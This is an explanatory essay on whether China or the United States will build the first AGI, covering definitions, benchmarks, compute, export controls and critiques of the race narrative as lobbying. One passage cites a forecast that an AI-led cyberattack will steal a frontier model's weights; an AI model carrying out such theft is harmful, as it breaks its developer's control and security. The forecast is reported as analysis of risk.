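# Will China build the first artificial general intelligence, and do looser ethics norms give it an edge?

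## What "the first AGI" and "looser ethics" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about whether one exists yet. Several American companies are trying to build it, the head of at least one large Chinese company has announced the same goal, and both governments treat advanced AI as a source of national power. A common prediction is that China will build AGI first because its researchers and firms work under fewer ethical constraints. Both "first" and "ethical constraints" can mean several things, and evidence about one meaning often doesn't apply to another.

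### Definitions of AGI

Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, 2026). He meant systems that rival the human brain and can take over any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, notes that Gubrud was writing about international security and had both military and industrial operations in mind, so the term has been linked to national rivalry from the start.

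OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote the best-known modern definition of AGI into its 2018 charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such a system has to do many kinds of work well without a person directing each step.

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define AGI by mental ability instead of economic work, as a system with the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They use a standard psychological model of human abilities to split cognition into ten parts, including knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, vision and several kinds of memory. Each part counts for a tenth of the score, and 100% means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its 2025 successor GPT-5 scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that Hendrycks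 and colleagues don't specify whether a system that performs only when prompted would count. If it would, a model could meet their definition but not OpenAI's, which requires autonomy.

Some definitions are much stricter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* requires an AGI to be on sale, outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert in that 2026 survey gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050. By contrast, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch of the company's GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026 that people may look back and decide that AGI dates from about then, and perhaps from that model. Live Science's *OpenAI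 claims we've entered the AGI era* reports his remark alongside objections from outside researchers.

The dates given for AGI range from 2026 to 2050 mostly because people define it differently. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", and Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* found no formal claim of AGI in OpenAI's launch materials. The term no longer has the legal force it once had in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, and Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concludes that it has become a marketing term. Jensen Huang, then head of the chip maker Nvidia, went further than Brockman and declared that AGI had arrived. The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). Both men had a commercial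 interest in announcing AGI, since OpenAI sells the models and Nvidia sells the chips.

### How the choice of test changes the winner

Suppose the test for AGI is a benchmark score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments without instructions, so a system has to explore to work out the rules and find the goal. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, reports two results for the same model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. They differ by harness, the software around a model that gives it the task and carries its notes forward. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with one that let it keep its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. If the bar were 90%, whether an American company crossed it in September would depend on which harness counts. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the puzzles are closed and rule-bound, unlike the real world.

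Replacing most remote workers is a harder test. The nearest thing to a measure is the Remote Labor Index, which Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page describes as 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, together worth over 6,000 hours of professional work. An AI agent attempts each project from start to finish, and graders ask whether a client could expect the same standard from a hired professional. The best result in Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* is 15.8%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, against 2.5% for the leader when the index opened. Even a very high score would leave room for argument. The tasks on such benchmarks are too self-contained to show that AI can do whole jobs, Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*

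Automating AI research is different again, because most of the evidence would sit inside one company. A laboratory whose models develop their successors need not sell those models or tell anyone about them. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, acknowledges that AGI's emergence may be neither a distinct event nor observable. People who expect each model to speed up the development of the next consider automating AI research the most important "first".

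An American laboratory could automate its own research and keep the system in-house, and a Chinese company could then be the first to sell a cheap model that outperforms top professionals across office work. In that case, the United States would be first by the research test, but China would be first by the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, since the American system was never on the market.

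Including physical skill in the definition would also change the field of contenders. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor abilities. *Wuhan's AI Development*, by Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) of Georgetown University, describes China's top state-funded institutes as exploring routes to AGI that depend on embodiment, meaning AI that learns by acting in an environment. Those institutes could be ahead in developing embodied AGI even if they are behind on chatbots.

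The Chinese phrase for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI", a much more modest goal. Misreading the term is the first misconception listed in CSET's *Chinese artificial general intelligence myths and misinformation*. Chinese companies often have no agreed definition even internally, according to Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, so an executive's remark about AGI may be a personal opinion.

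### Building, releasing and deploying

Even under a single definition, three dates can differ: the day a developer has the system, the day outsiders can use it, and the day it is in use across an economy.

A comparison of released models can miss whatever a company is holding back. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but kept its most dangerous cyber capabilities for a small group of vetted users. It also built a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, but abandoned the planned rollout over safety concerns, as Live Science reports. If either model had been the first AGI by some agreed test, the public would have got access to it late or only in part. Most Chinese developers instead publish their best models as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so releasing one comes close to giving the system to everyone.

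Deploying AI most widely is a separate contest, and many observers think China is winning it. According to Minval Politika's summary, an article in *Foreign Affairs* argues that the United States leads here too, because its firms already use far more cloud computing and business software, while some small Chinese hospitals that tried DeepSeek's models had no systems to feed them data. This account is second-hand, so it is limited evidence. The two presidents also talk about different contests. At the Asia-Pacific summit in November 2026, Donald Trump claimed American leadership in "superintelligence", a word for AI well beyond human ability. Xi Jinping has spent the year offering open-source AI to developing countries, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). CNAS adds that a country that builds AGI must still turn it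 into wealth or military strength, at a lower cost than the alternatives, and might fail.

### The contenders and how they make a model

Five American companies lead the field: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* divides the Chinese companies into technology giants and start-ups. The giants are Alibaba (online retail and cloud computing), ByteDance (the company behind TikTok) and Tencent (owner of the messaging service WeChat). The start-ups include Moonshot AI, Zhipu (called Z.ai abroad) and DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable model caused Nvidia's market value to fall by almost $600 billion in one day in January 2025. All eleven are companies with customers and investors to satisfy. "China will build AGI"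 therefore means that one of these six Chinese firms will build it, with more or less help from the state.

They all use roughly the same method to make a frontier model, which is a model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. They start with a network that has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pre-training, the developer runs enormous quantities of text through the network, which repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a word. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the parameters to make the right answers slightly more likely. The resulting model holds a great deal of knowledge about language and the world, but it only continues the text it is given.

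Post-training makes the model useful. Developers train it on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training reinforces whatever led to the successes. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a computer can often check the answer. A developer can also take a shortcut called distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of a stronger one.

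The balance between these stages has shifted quickly towards post-training. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, cites estimates by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis. By those estimates, post-training used about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and was heading for 55% by late 2026, with pre-training falling from 67% to 7%.

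Compute, the processing power that comes mostly from specialised AI chips, limits every stage, including running the finished model. Electricity helps only a developer that has the chips and memory to use it. All developers get their pre-training data largely from the same public internet, and Qian puts Chinese at only about 1.1% of web content. A large population under surveillance is therefore less of an asset than it sounds. Post-training needs specialised material, such as expert-written problems and simulated workplaces, which companies have to commission or buy. Developers also need skilled researchers to decide which experiments should get the chips, and money to fund all of this.

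### Six kinds of ethical constraint

An ethical constraint, broadly, is any rule, review, norm or promise that stops or delays a developer for moral or safety reasons. People who say that China has "looser ethics" seldom say which kind of constraint they mean. CNAS (2025), announcing Bill Drexel's report *Promethean Rivalry*, divides the moral stakes of the rivalry into conflict norms, state power, bioethics and catastrophic risk. For the question of speed, sorting constraints by what they require of a developer is more useful.

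| Kind of constraint | What it asks of a developer | Where it can cost time |
|---|---|---|
| Research-ethics review | Approval from a committee before a study on people or animals | Experiments with human subjects, medical and brain research |
| Privacy law | A lawful basis for collecting and using personal data | Assembling training data |
| Content control | A model that does not produce forbidden material | Filtering data, post-training, approval before release |
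| Limits on military use | Refusal or restriction of weapons and intelligence work | Contracts and customers, seldom training itself |
| Product-safety law | Tests, documentation, incident reports, liability for harm | Mostly between building and releasing |
| Developers' own safety commitments | Whatever the developer promised: tests, restricted access, a delay, a halt | Any stage |

The table includes content control because the Chinese state justifies it as protecting society, and because developers have to spend effort stopping a model from discussing forbidden subjects, whatever the motive for the rules. It fits less easily than the other entries, since many people outside China would call the political part censorship rather than ethics.

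Safety commitments vary most, since each company writes its own. In its charter, OpenAI promises that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival qualified. Companies can also revise their commitments. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, issued new principles in April 2026 that put less weight on AGI than the charter had, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

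A country can be loose on one kind of constraint and strict on another. Chinese developers censor politically sensitive topics in their models, yet in September 2025 China still had no broad, foundational AI law. Trump told the November summit that the United States opposes any regulation that would control or stifle superintelligence, yet about two months earlier OpenAI, an American company, had held back a finished model on safety grounds. Looser ethics gives a developer an edge in building AGI only where stricter rules would have delayed its data, experiments or training. Permission to sell to an army may bring in money, but it does not directly speed up training. A company that skips a pre-release safety test can release its model weeks earlier but may not have built it any sooner.

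### The three main answers

One answer is that China will be first because its developers face fewer ethical constraints and will keep going while American ones stop to test and comply. Qian quotes a conditional version from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who says that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. Anthropic competes with those projects.

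The opposing answer is that the United States will be first because it has far more computing power. The analyst Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that this advantage would be decisive if compute and a race to AGI were all that mattered.

Others say that China is not racing to build AGI first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, in The Wire China (2025), argue that American companies are racing one another and using fear of Chinese AGI to justify it. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing in other ways. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* takes the opposite view of Beijing's aims.

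## The case that China will be first because it is less constrained

*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history published in 2026 by the AI-policy publication Transformer, traces American fears of losing an AI race to China to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The prediction that looser ethics would decide the race soon followed. The people who first made it were mostly talking about using AI in payments, policing, transport and war. The argument changed when people later applied it to AGI.

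### Data, speed and the Pentagon, 2018 to 2021

Kai-Fu Lee once ran Google's business in China and now invests in Chinese AI start-ups. In his 2018 book *AI Superpowers* he predicted that China would overtake the United States in AI within a decade, as Fortune (2018) reported. One reason he gave was China's "techno-utilitarian" policy. He told the consulting firm McKinsey that the Chinese government gets a new technology out first and corrects problems as they come up, while Western countries tend to want to debate privacy, security and bias beforehand. He said that when jobs are at stake, the American truckers' union will ask the president to slow things down, while China will go ahead at full speed.

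Lee claimed only a modest advantage. In a passage quoted by the German website ndion, he says techno-utilitarianism gives "a certain advantage" in preparing a society and economy to use AI. Part of his contrast is about funding more than ethics. American politics "aggressively punishes missteps or waste in funding technological upgrades", he writes in a line that the study guide SuperSummary quotes, whereas China rewards early investment. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, quotes him as saying that China probably punishes the sale of users' data more harshly than America or Europe does. He added that Chinese users are more willing to trade some privacy for security or convenience.

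A simpler story was already conventional by 2019, when the security expert Bruce Schneier described it in *Data, Surveillance, and the AI Arms Race*, published on Schneier on Security. In that story, America holds itself back by protecting privacy, while China, an unrestrained surveillance state, uses all the data it collects to build increasingly powerful AI.

Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made a fuller case in *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, published by the Belfer Center in August 2020. They wrote that "constitutional constraints and different values" lead the United States to deliberately forfeit the race in some areas. Their main example was facial recognition. San Francisco had banned the technology, while the Communist Party had given China's top four facial-recognition firms access to a database of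 over 1.4 billion citizens' photos. One investor estimated that Chinese firms had a million times more images than American ones. Allison and Schmidt described China's laws, its public attitudes to privacy and its close ties between companies and government as "green lights", and said America and Europe had plenty of yellow and red ones.

Allison and Schmidt expected the United States to keep a narrow lead for five years, after which China would catch up and quickly pass it. Those five years ended in August 2025, and American companies still lead. Allison and Schmidt also gave a reason to doubt that their argument applies to AGI. They thought China would have the advantage if progress in the coming decade depended on implementation, where the quantity of good data matters most, and America would have it if progress depended on breakthroughs such as deep learning. Building AGI would presumably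 take breakthroughs. Their claim that brain power matters more than computing power in AI no longer holds up well, since compute now limits every stage of making a frontier model.

Nicolas Chaillan, the US Air Force's first chief software officer, resigned in September 2021. DW's *US has lost AI race with China, ex-Pentagon chief says* (2021) reports that he told the *Financial Times* the contest with China was "a done deal". According to the Taipei Times (2021), he blamed slow innovation, the reluctance of companies such as Google to work with the government on AI, and extensive ethical debates. He said Chinese companies were investing massively without regard to ethics.

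Chaillan's resignation letter is mostly about other problems at the Pentagon. The War Zone, a defence news site, quotes his complaint that the Pentagon put officers with no relevant experience in charge of computer systems for millions of users. He also said he had spent his time "fixing basic cloud things and laptops". Within days of the interview, he insisted, "I never said we lost the AI war", only that America would lose it if it didn't wake up. The Army's chief information officer, Raj Iyer, called the claim that China led in military AI "absolutely not true". Even if Chaillan was right about the armed forces, slow military purchasing doesn't slow a private laboratory training a model.

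Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, sees only two outcomes: "we own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI". If those are the only possibilities, time that Americans spend debating whether to build military AI helps adversaries who won't hold the same debate. Palantir supplies AI to armed forces and has won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion, according to Transformer.

### The newer argument about pausing

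After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, three ideas became popular in Washington: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. Anyone who accepts all three has reason to worry about even a short delay, because a country that reaches AGI a few months late might be unable to catch up, unlike a city that adopts facial recognition a year late.

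In the newer argument, ethics matters because democracies may pause for moral or safety reasons and China will not. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued along these lines in January 2025. That month, DeepSeek released its R1 model on the same day that Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI. Sacks said that the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". R1 was weak evidence for that. DeepSeek had built it while the order was in force, so its quality showed that a Chinese company was close behind, but not that the order had slowed any American developer. The publication Transformer lists Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI among Sacks's investments.

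Similar statements multiplied in 2025 and 2026:

- Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "must win the AI war". Scale AI had received a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022.
- OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan and invoked it in every policy proposal, including a request to relax copyright limits on training data.
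- The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, warned that a patchwork of state AI laws would give China a chance to "surge ahead".
- Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, wrote in 2026 that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard.

The newer argument, about a pause, doesn't depend on a lasting difference between the two countries' habits and rules, as Lee, Allison and Schmidt's did. It could hold even if Chinese developers face stricter rules from day to day, but only if China kept going when America paused and the pause outlasted the American lead, as in Amodei's version of the claim.

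### Four premises and the evidence on them

Neither version says outright why China would be first to AGI in particular. To get there from looser ethics takes four premises:

1. Ethical constraints slow the building of AGI.
2. China's constraints are looser than America's.
3. The difference is large enough to outweigh the other inputs, such as chips, talent and money.
4. China will use its freedom to build AGI.

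All four claims have to be true for the argument to work. If one is false, China might still be first, but for some other reason, such as better research or cheaper electricity.

The best support for the claim that constraints slow the building of AGI is OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, but that delayed the release of a model it had already built. Some work that looks like an ethical burden has also made models better. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, gives an example in a 2023 interview, *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*. OpenAI's InstructGPT used human feedback to make a language model both more useful and less toxic, and Ding thinks this advance may explain more of the step from GPT-3 to ChatGPT than scale does. He had reviewed 26 Chinese language models from 2020 to 2022 and found nothing like it. A developer that skipped such work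 because it seemed to serve only ethical aims would have missed one of the main advances of the period.

In *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), Jeffrey Ding disputed the premise that China's constraints are looser. He listed the belief that China has "little to no discussion" of AI ethics and safety among four common myths. His main evidence was a 2017 book by Tencent's research institute and others, which called for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI. At a seminar to launch the book, the dean of Tsinghua University's law school said that people should embrace AI rather than worry too much, while another legal scholar wanted to tackle the problems in advance. Ding acknowledged that other Chinese AI leaders dismissed calls for regulation. The British innovation foundation Nesta later agreed with him that the supposed lack of debate was a Western misconception, and found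 that Chinese AI principles largely matched those elsewhere.

Debate about ethics doesn't necessarily constrain AI development, though, and Ding's early evidence shows much more debate than delay. MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China, notes that Beijing oversees the debate and keeps it within strict limits. Ding said in 2023 that discussion of AGI and long-term safety was less robust and deep in China than in the West. About half of the roughly 20 language models he had examined came with a section on ethics, governance or safety, mostly about bias, fairness and toxic content.

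The looser-ethics view is strongest on public opposition. Americans can sue, strike, campaign and vote against AI. Opinion surveys suggest that Chinese citizens are also more relaxed about it. Allison and Schmidt cited one in which people willing to share personal data for health and safety outnumbered the unwilling by five to one, while Americans split evenly. Yaqiu Wang's *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026) attributes the lack of opposition in China to "control, not consent". If she is right, the surveys are weak evidence of what people would accept if they were free to object. But the reason for the lack of opposition may not matter for the speed of development, because a government that can suppress objections doesn't have to wait for them to be settled.

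The same government can suddenly stop an industry. *Competing Values Will Shape US-China AI Race* (Valerie Shen and Kessler, 2024) describes the regulatory crackdown that began in 2020, when Beijing halted the stock-market listing of the payments company Ant Group after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised the authorities. The campaign wiped $1.1 trillion off the value of China's big technology companies. Censorship is a more routine burden. Ding pointed out that training won't catch every forbidden subject, so a Chinese company with a public chatbot probably also has to filter the chatbot's answers, which OpenAI doesn't need to do. Some objections are still voiced publicly. An investigation into the algorithms that set delivery drivers' deadlines caused a public backlash, and Chinese academics have criticised facial recognition in the Beijing metro.

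Most of the examples on both sides of this argument concern cameras, payments and jobs, and not the training of frontier models.

**Could the difference outweigh chips, talent and money?** Ding tried to estimate this in 2018, when China's weaker privacy protections were expected to give it a major advantage in data. His index averaged each country's estimated share of the world total for four inputs: hardware, data, research and algorithms, and the commercial AI industry. The United States scored 33 out of 100 and China 17, with China ahead only on data. For the two countries to tie, data would need more than four times the weight of each other input, or over 57% of the total. Ding called the index a first-cut estimate, and its numbers are now eight years old, but they still show how heavily data would have to count for China's lead in it to offset the US lead in the other inputs.

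The claim that looser ethics norms will help China build AGI first is more plausible if the race is close. One long safety delay could erase an American lead of a few months, but no realistic ethics review would erase a lead of five years. China would also need enough chips to exploit a delay.

Commercial pressure can constrain a developer, just as ethical rules can. Ding observed in 2023 that China's best laboratories, at companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, had to meet commercial targets, while OpenAI and DeepMind had more freedom to explore. He estimated that Chinese laboratories took one and a half to two years to match GPT-3. The freedom to explore may have helped OpenAI and DeepMind more than any relief from ethical rules helped their Chinese rivals.

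The case also assumes that China would use its freedom to pursue AGI. Lee, Allison and Schmidt didn't need this premise, because they expected China to use AI in shops, factories, cities and government. A country could use all its ethical freedom for surveillance and drones without getting any closer to AGI. Transformer notes that China's AI+ Initiative, its broadest national plan for AI, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, and that Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power. The Jamestown Foundation interprets Beijing's aims very differently.

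Two other critics, Jaron Lanier and Glen Weyl of Microsoft, rejected the goal that all four premises share. Their WIRED article *AI is an Ideology, Not a Technology* (2020) summarises the narrative that China has fewer limits on data collection, AI needs ever more data, and whichever power first builds superhuman intelligence will probably dominate. They granted that this logic is powerful if one accepts the story, but suggested that the West's weakness might be the idea of AI itself rather than its respect for privacy. They argued that "AI" names no specific technical advance and obscures the work of the people who make the software possible. When a program learns to tell cats from dogs, for example, one could equally say that people defined the difference by supplying examples. Their argument is a reason to want something other than AGI, but a government would still have to decide what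 to do if AGI is possible and a rival is building it.

### The charge that the race story is a lobbying tool

Technology companies have cited the threat of Chinese competition to argue against many kinds of regulation. In 2018, when the US Senate questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook's handling of personal data, he warned that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave Americans behind their Chinese competitors. He had also prepared the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies" in case anyone at a congressional hearing proposed splitting up Facebook, as a photograph of his notes showed. His deputy, Sheryl Sandberg, made a similar point in 2019.

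The AI Now Institute collected these examples in 2023 and argued that companies and national-security figures were using the race to resist antitrust, privacy and accountability rules. Its most damaging example is a 2021 letter in which twelve former defence and intelligence officials warned that antitrust bills would harm national security. *Politico* found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to big technology companies.

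Transformer adds examples from AI safety. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models before release. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In August 2025 the same firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. This older example is more telling because officials could check the claim about China, and one concluded that it was "just being used as a sales pitch".

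The critics have interests of their own. AI Now campaigns for tougher regulation. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. Transformer's article draws on a forthcoming paper co-written by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who made a similar case in The Wire China, so the two articles are not independent.

Defenders of the race story answer that the danger is real even if the people pointing it out profit from doing so. The investor Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, calls Chinese global dominance the greatest single risk of AI, and Sacks complained that American rules bind only Americans. Transformer, one of the critics, accepts that some people who tell the story sincerely believe it and have legitimate concerns. People who tell the story also disagree about policy. Anthropic's Dario Amodei cites the Chinese threat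 to argue for tighter export controls on chips, while Nvidia says that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Each position suits the company that holds it, because Chinese developers are Anthropic's rivals and Nvidia's potential customers.

A company's financial motive doesn't prove its prediction false, but it is a good reason not to take the company's word for it. The claim that Chinese firms operate without restraint was already doubtful when American lobbyists were making it. AI Now points out that Beijing was then tightening its data-protection law and taking antitrust action against Alibaba and Tencent, while the United States still had no federal privacy law.

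## The case that the United States will be first

People who expect the United States to build AGI first usually argue that more computing power and money produce more capable models, and that American companies have far more of both. These companies also increasingly use their models to help develop the next ones, so being ahead could help them get further ahead. If this argument is right, looser rules in China matter little, because developers can't take advantage of them without chips.

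### An older argument about invention

An early argument for the United States rested on its open society rather than on chips. In June 2020, two months before Allison and Schmidt warned that China would overtake America, the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2020), in *China Won’t Win the Race for AI Dominance*, compared the fear of China with the American fear of Japanese computers in the 1980s. He thought China's advantage in data was "hugely overblown", because data seldom helps with problems other than the one it was collected for. Surveillance footage, for example, doesn't help researchers discover drugs. He thought AI needed a way to learn more from less data, and he expected an open society to find it.

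Frey argued from economic history that a government can plan imitation, since it knows what it wants to copy, but can't plan an invention nobody has thought of yet. The Soviet Union and Japan both grew quickly by adopting foreign technology, but neither overtook the United States. Frey expected China to stall at the same point, and expected censorship and enforced conformity to make the stall worse. None of the 100 most cited patents since 2003 had come from China.

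Frey's point about data has held up better than his point about invention. Chan, the Brookings analyst who testified to Congress in April 2026, said that Chinese laboratories are making genuine innovations and that American researchers recognise them. Frey also underrated how far companies could get by scaling up existing methods. He acknowledged that America could lose its advantage by restricting immigration or by imitating China and propping up national champions.

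### Why computing power should decide it

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) gives the fullest statement of the newer argument. Anthropic says that capability has risen with compute for more than a decade, and that most of the gains came simply from using more compute. A company also needs chips to serve its customers, whose payments help buy more chips, and to run the many experiments through which researchers find better methods. Anthropic rejects the idea that clever algorithms can replace compute, because a laboratory short of chips will, on average, find fewer such algorithms.

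Writers with no AI model to sell agree that the imbalance in compute is large. In Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race*, Colin Kahl of Stanford University calls compute America's most significant advantage, though he denies that either country can achieve true dominance. He estimates that American firms control roughly 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms about 10%. Chan compared the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026 with the $53 billion that Alibaba planned to spend over three years. In *Two Loops* (2026), the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, also credits compute with keeping the best American models a step ahead.

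A rough calculation can convert a ratio of chips into a lead in months. Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. A country with a seventh of the leader's compute would then need about 21 months to match what the leader can do now. The figure of a third is only an illustration, and national totals are a poor guide to how much compute goes into any one model. But 21 months is much longer than the actual lag, which both Chan and Anthropic put at several months or more.

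Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to loopholes: Chinese companies smuggle in American chips, rent others in foreign data centres, and distil American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. It thinks closing these loopholes could widen the American lead to 12 to 24 months by 2028. Chan accepts that the loopholes exist but says that distillation improves a model only to a limited extent and that Chinese efficiency gains are real. If he is right, stricter enforcement would extend the lead by less than Anthropic hopes.

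Anthropic competes with the companies that its proposals would hurt, and its prediction is conditional. In its second scenario, Washington leaves the loopholes open or relaxes the controls, and the two countries are nearly level in 2028. Anthropic warns in its introduction that Chinese companies could overtake America, but in the scenario itself their models are still a few months behind. America would therefore probably build AGI first in both scenarios, though only just in the second, where China might also put its slightly weaker models to better use.

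### Does automated research already compound?

Anthropic's strongest claim is that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage", and that this effect will strengthen as models do more of the research. The lead will compound only if AI speeds up the leader's research more than it speeds up the follower's.

Suppose China is six months behind and both countries advance at the same pace. If AI tools then make American research 50% faster and leave Chinese research unchanged, the Americans will make as much progress in a year as China makes in 18 months. At its own pace, China will then be 12 months behind instead of six. But if Chinese laboratories get equally good tools six months after the Americans, they will stay six months behind. That gap would still matter more than before, because laboratories would make more progress in six months.

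Anthropic offers little evidence that this is already happening. It reports that developers increasingly use AI to train new models, but it doesn't measure how much this speeds up the research. Its most striking example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected partners in April 2026. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. That is a big jump in a skill close to AI research, but AI research also requires deciding which experiments are worth running.

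Some Chinese researchers fear they are falling further behind. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Tang Jie of Zhipu warned that the gap with the United States might be widening, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. However, the executives there blamed a shortage of compute and American export controls. A shortage of chips would explain a widening gap just as well as the compounding theory would.

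Other evidence from 2026 counts against a runaway American lead. The USCC found that the gap had narrowed dramatically during 2025, when American laboratories already had AI coding tools. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 took first place on a leaderboard for web development, where a compounding American advantage in coding should show up early. *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), from the annual State of AI Report written by investors, forecasts that in the coming year an autonomous AI team will set its own agenda and beat human-led model research given equal time and compute, so it evidently assumes this had not happened yet.

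There are also two reasons why compounding might stay weak. First, competitors can benefit from it too. Anthropic complains that Chinese laboratories use American models in their own research, so each improvement in an American model that outsiders can reach also speeds up the competition. A company could prevent this by keeping its best research model in-house, but it would lose the revenue from selling it. Second, experiments need chips however clever the researcher is. If a laboratory already has more ideas than it can test, thousands of additional AI researchers will mostly add ideas that have to wait for chips. That bottleneck would preserve an advantage for whoever has the most chips, but it would also keep the lead from growing very quickly.

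So AI is helping with AI research, but nobody has yet shown that it is making the American lead grow.

### What could overturn the prediction

The compute argument depends on more chips continuing to produce better models. Anthropic relies on scaling laws, which are observed patterns in how performance improves as developers add compute and data. These patterns might not hold all the way to AGI. If returns fell sharply, American companies would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on barely noticeable improvements, and a competitor with a tenth of the budget would catch up.

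A Chinese laboratory might also find a much more efficient method. Chan writes that scarcity has pushed Chinese developers to look for one. Many of their models use a "mixture of experts", which activates only some of the parameters for each fragment of text, so a very large model needs much less computation to run. They also store parameters less precisely, in as few as four bits each, which saves memory but can make a model worse if taken too far. DeepSeek has developed a version of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each part of a text to the others, that needs less computation, and Zhipu has adopted it.

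The United States still leads, partly because Chinese developers usually publish their methods, which American companies can then copy and run on more chips. Secret methods would threaten that lead more, and Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories are starting to keep their best models proprietary.

Stealing a model would be quicker than developing one. A model's weights, or trained parameters, are a very large file, and anyone who stole it would have the model without paying to train it. The State of AI Report predicts that by late 2027 an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a leading laboratory's closed frontier model. The thieves would still need chips to run the model, and they would not have its successor. If the stolen model were already AGI, America would still have built it first, perhaps by only a few days. A country that wanted to build AGI first would gain more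 from stealing an earlier model that was good at AI research.

Washington could also lose its advantage by selling China large numbers of advanced chips. Anthropic wants tighter export controls, and in its second scenario looser controls are one of several reasons China keeps up. Chan wants to keep the controls on cutting-edge chips, but he thinks they can only slow China in the near term and have spurred it to build its own chip industry. On his account, even strict controls might reduce America's advantage in the long run. The two positions are compatible if AGI arrives soon, but Chan's worry matters more if it takes until the 2040s.

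Finally, a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of new chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the most advanced processors for Nvidia and most of its American competitors. Existing data centres would keep running, so America would not lose its lead immediately. But it would add compute more slowly, while China's own factories, which make worse chips in smaller numbers, might keep going. A longer interruption would erode more of the American lead.

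### Forecasts of who will be first

No public forecast with many participants covers which country will build the first AGI. The closest-sounding market, *Will China or the US announce AGI*, had three traders and pays out if either country announces AGI by the end of 2030, so its price doesn't show which one is more likely to do so. The available forecasts are about companies, leaderboards or economic growth.

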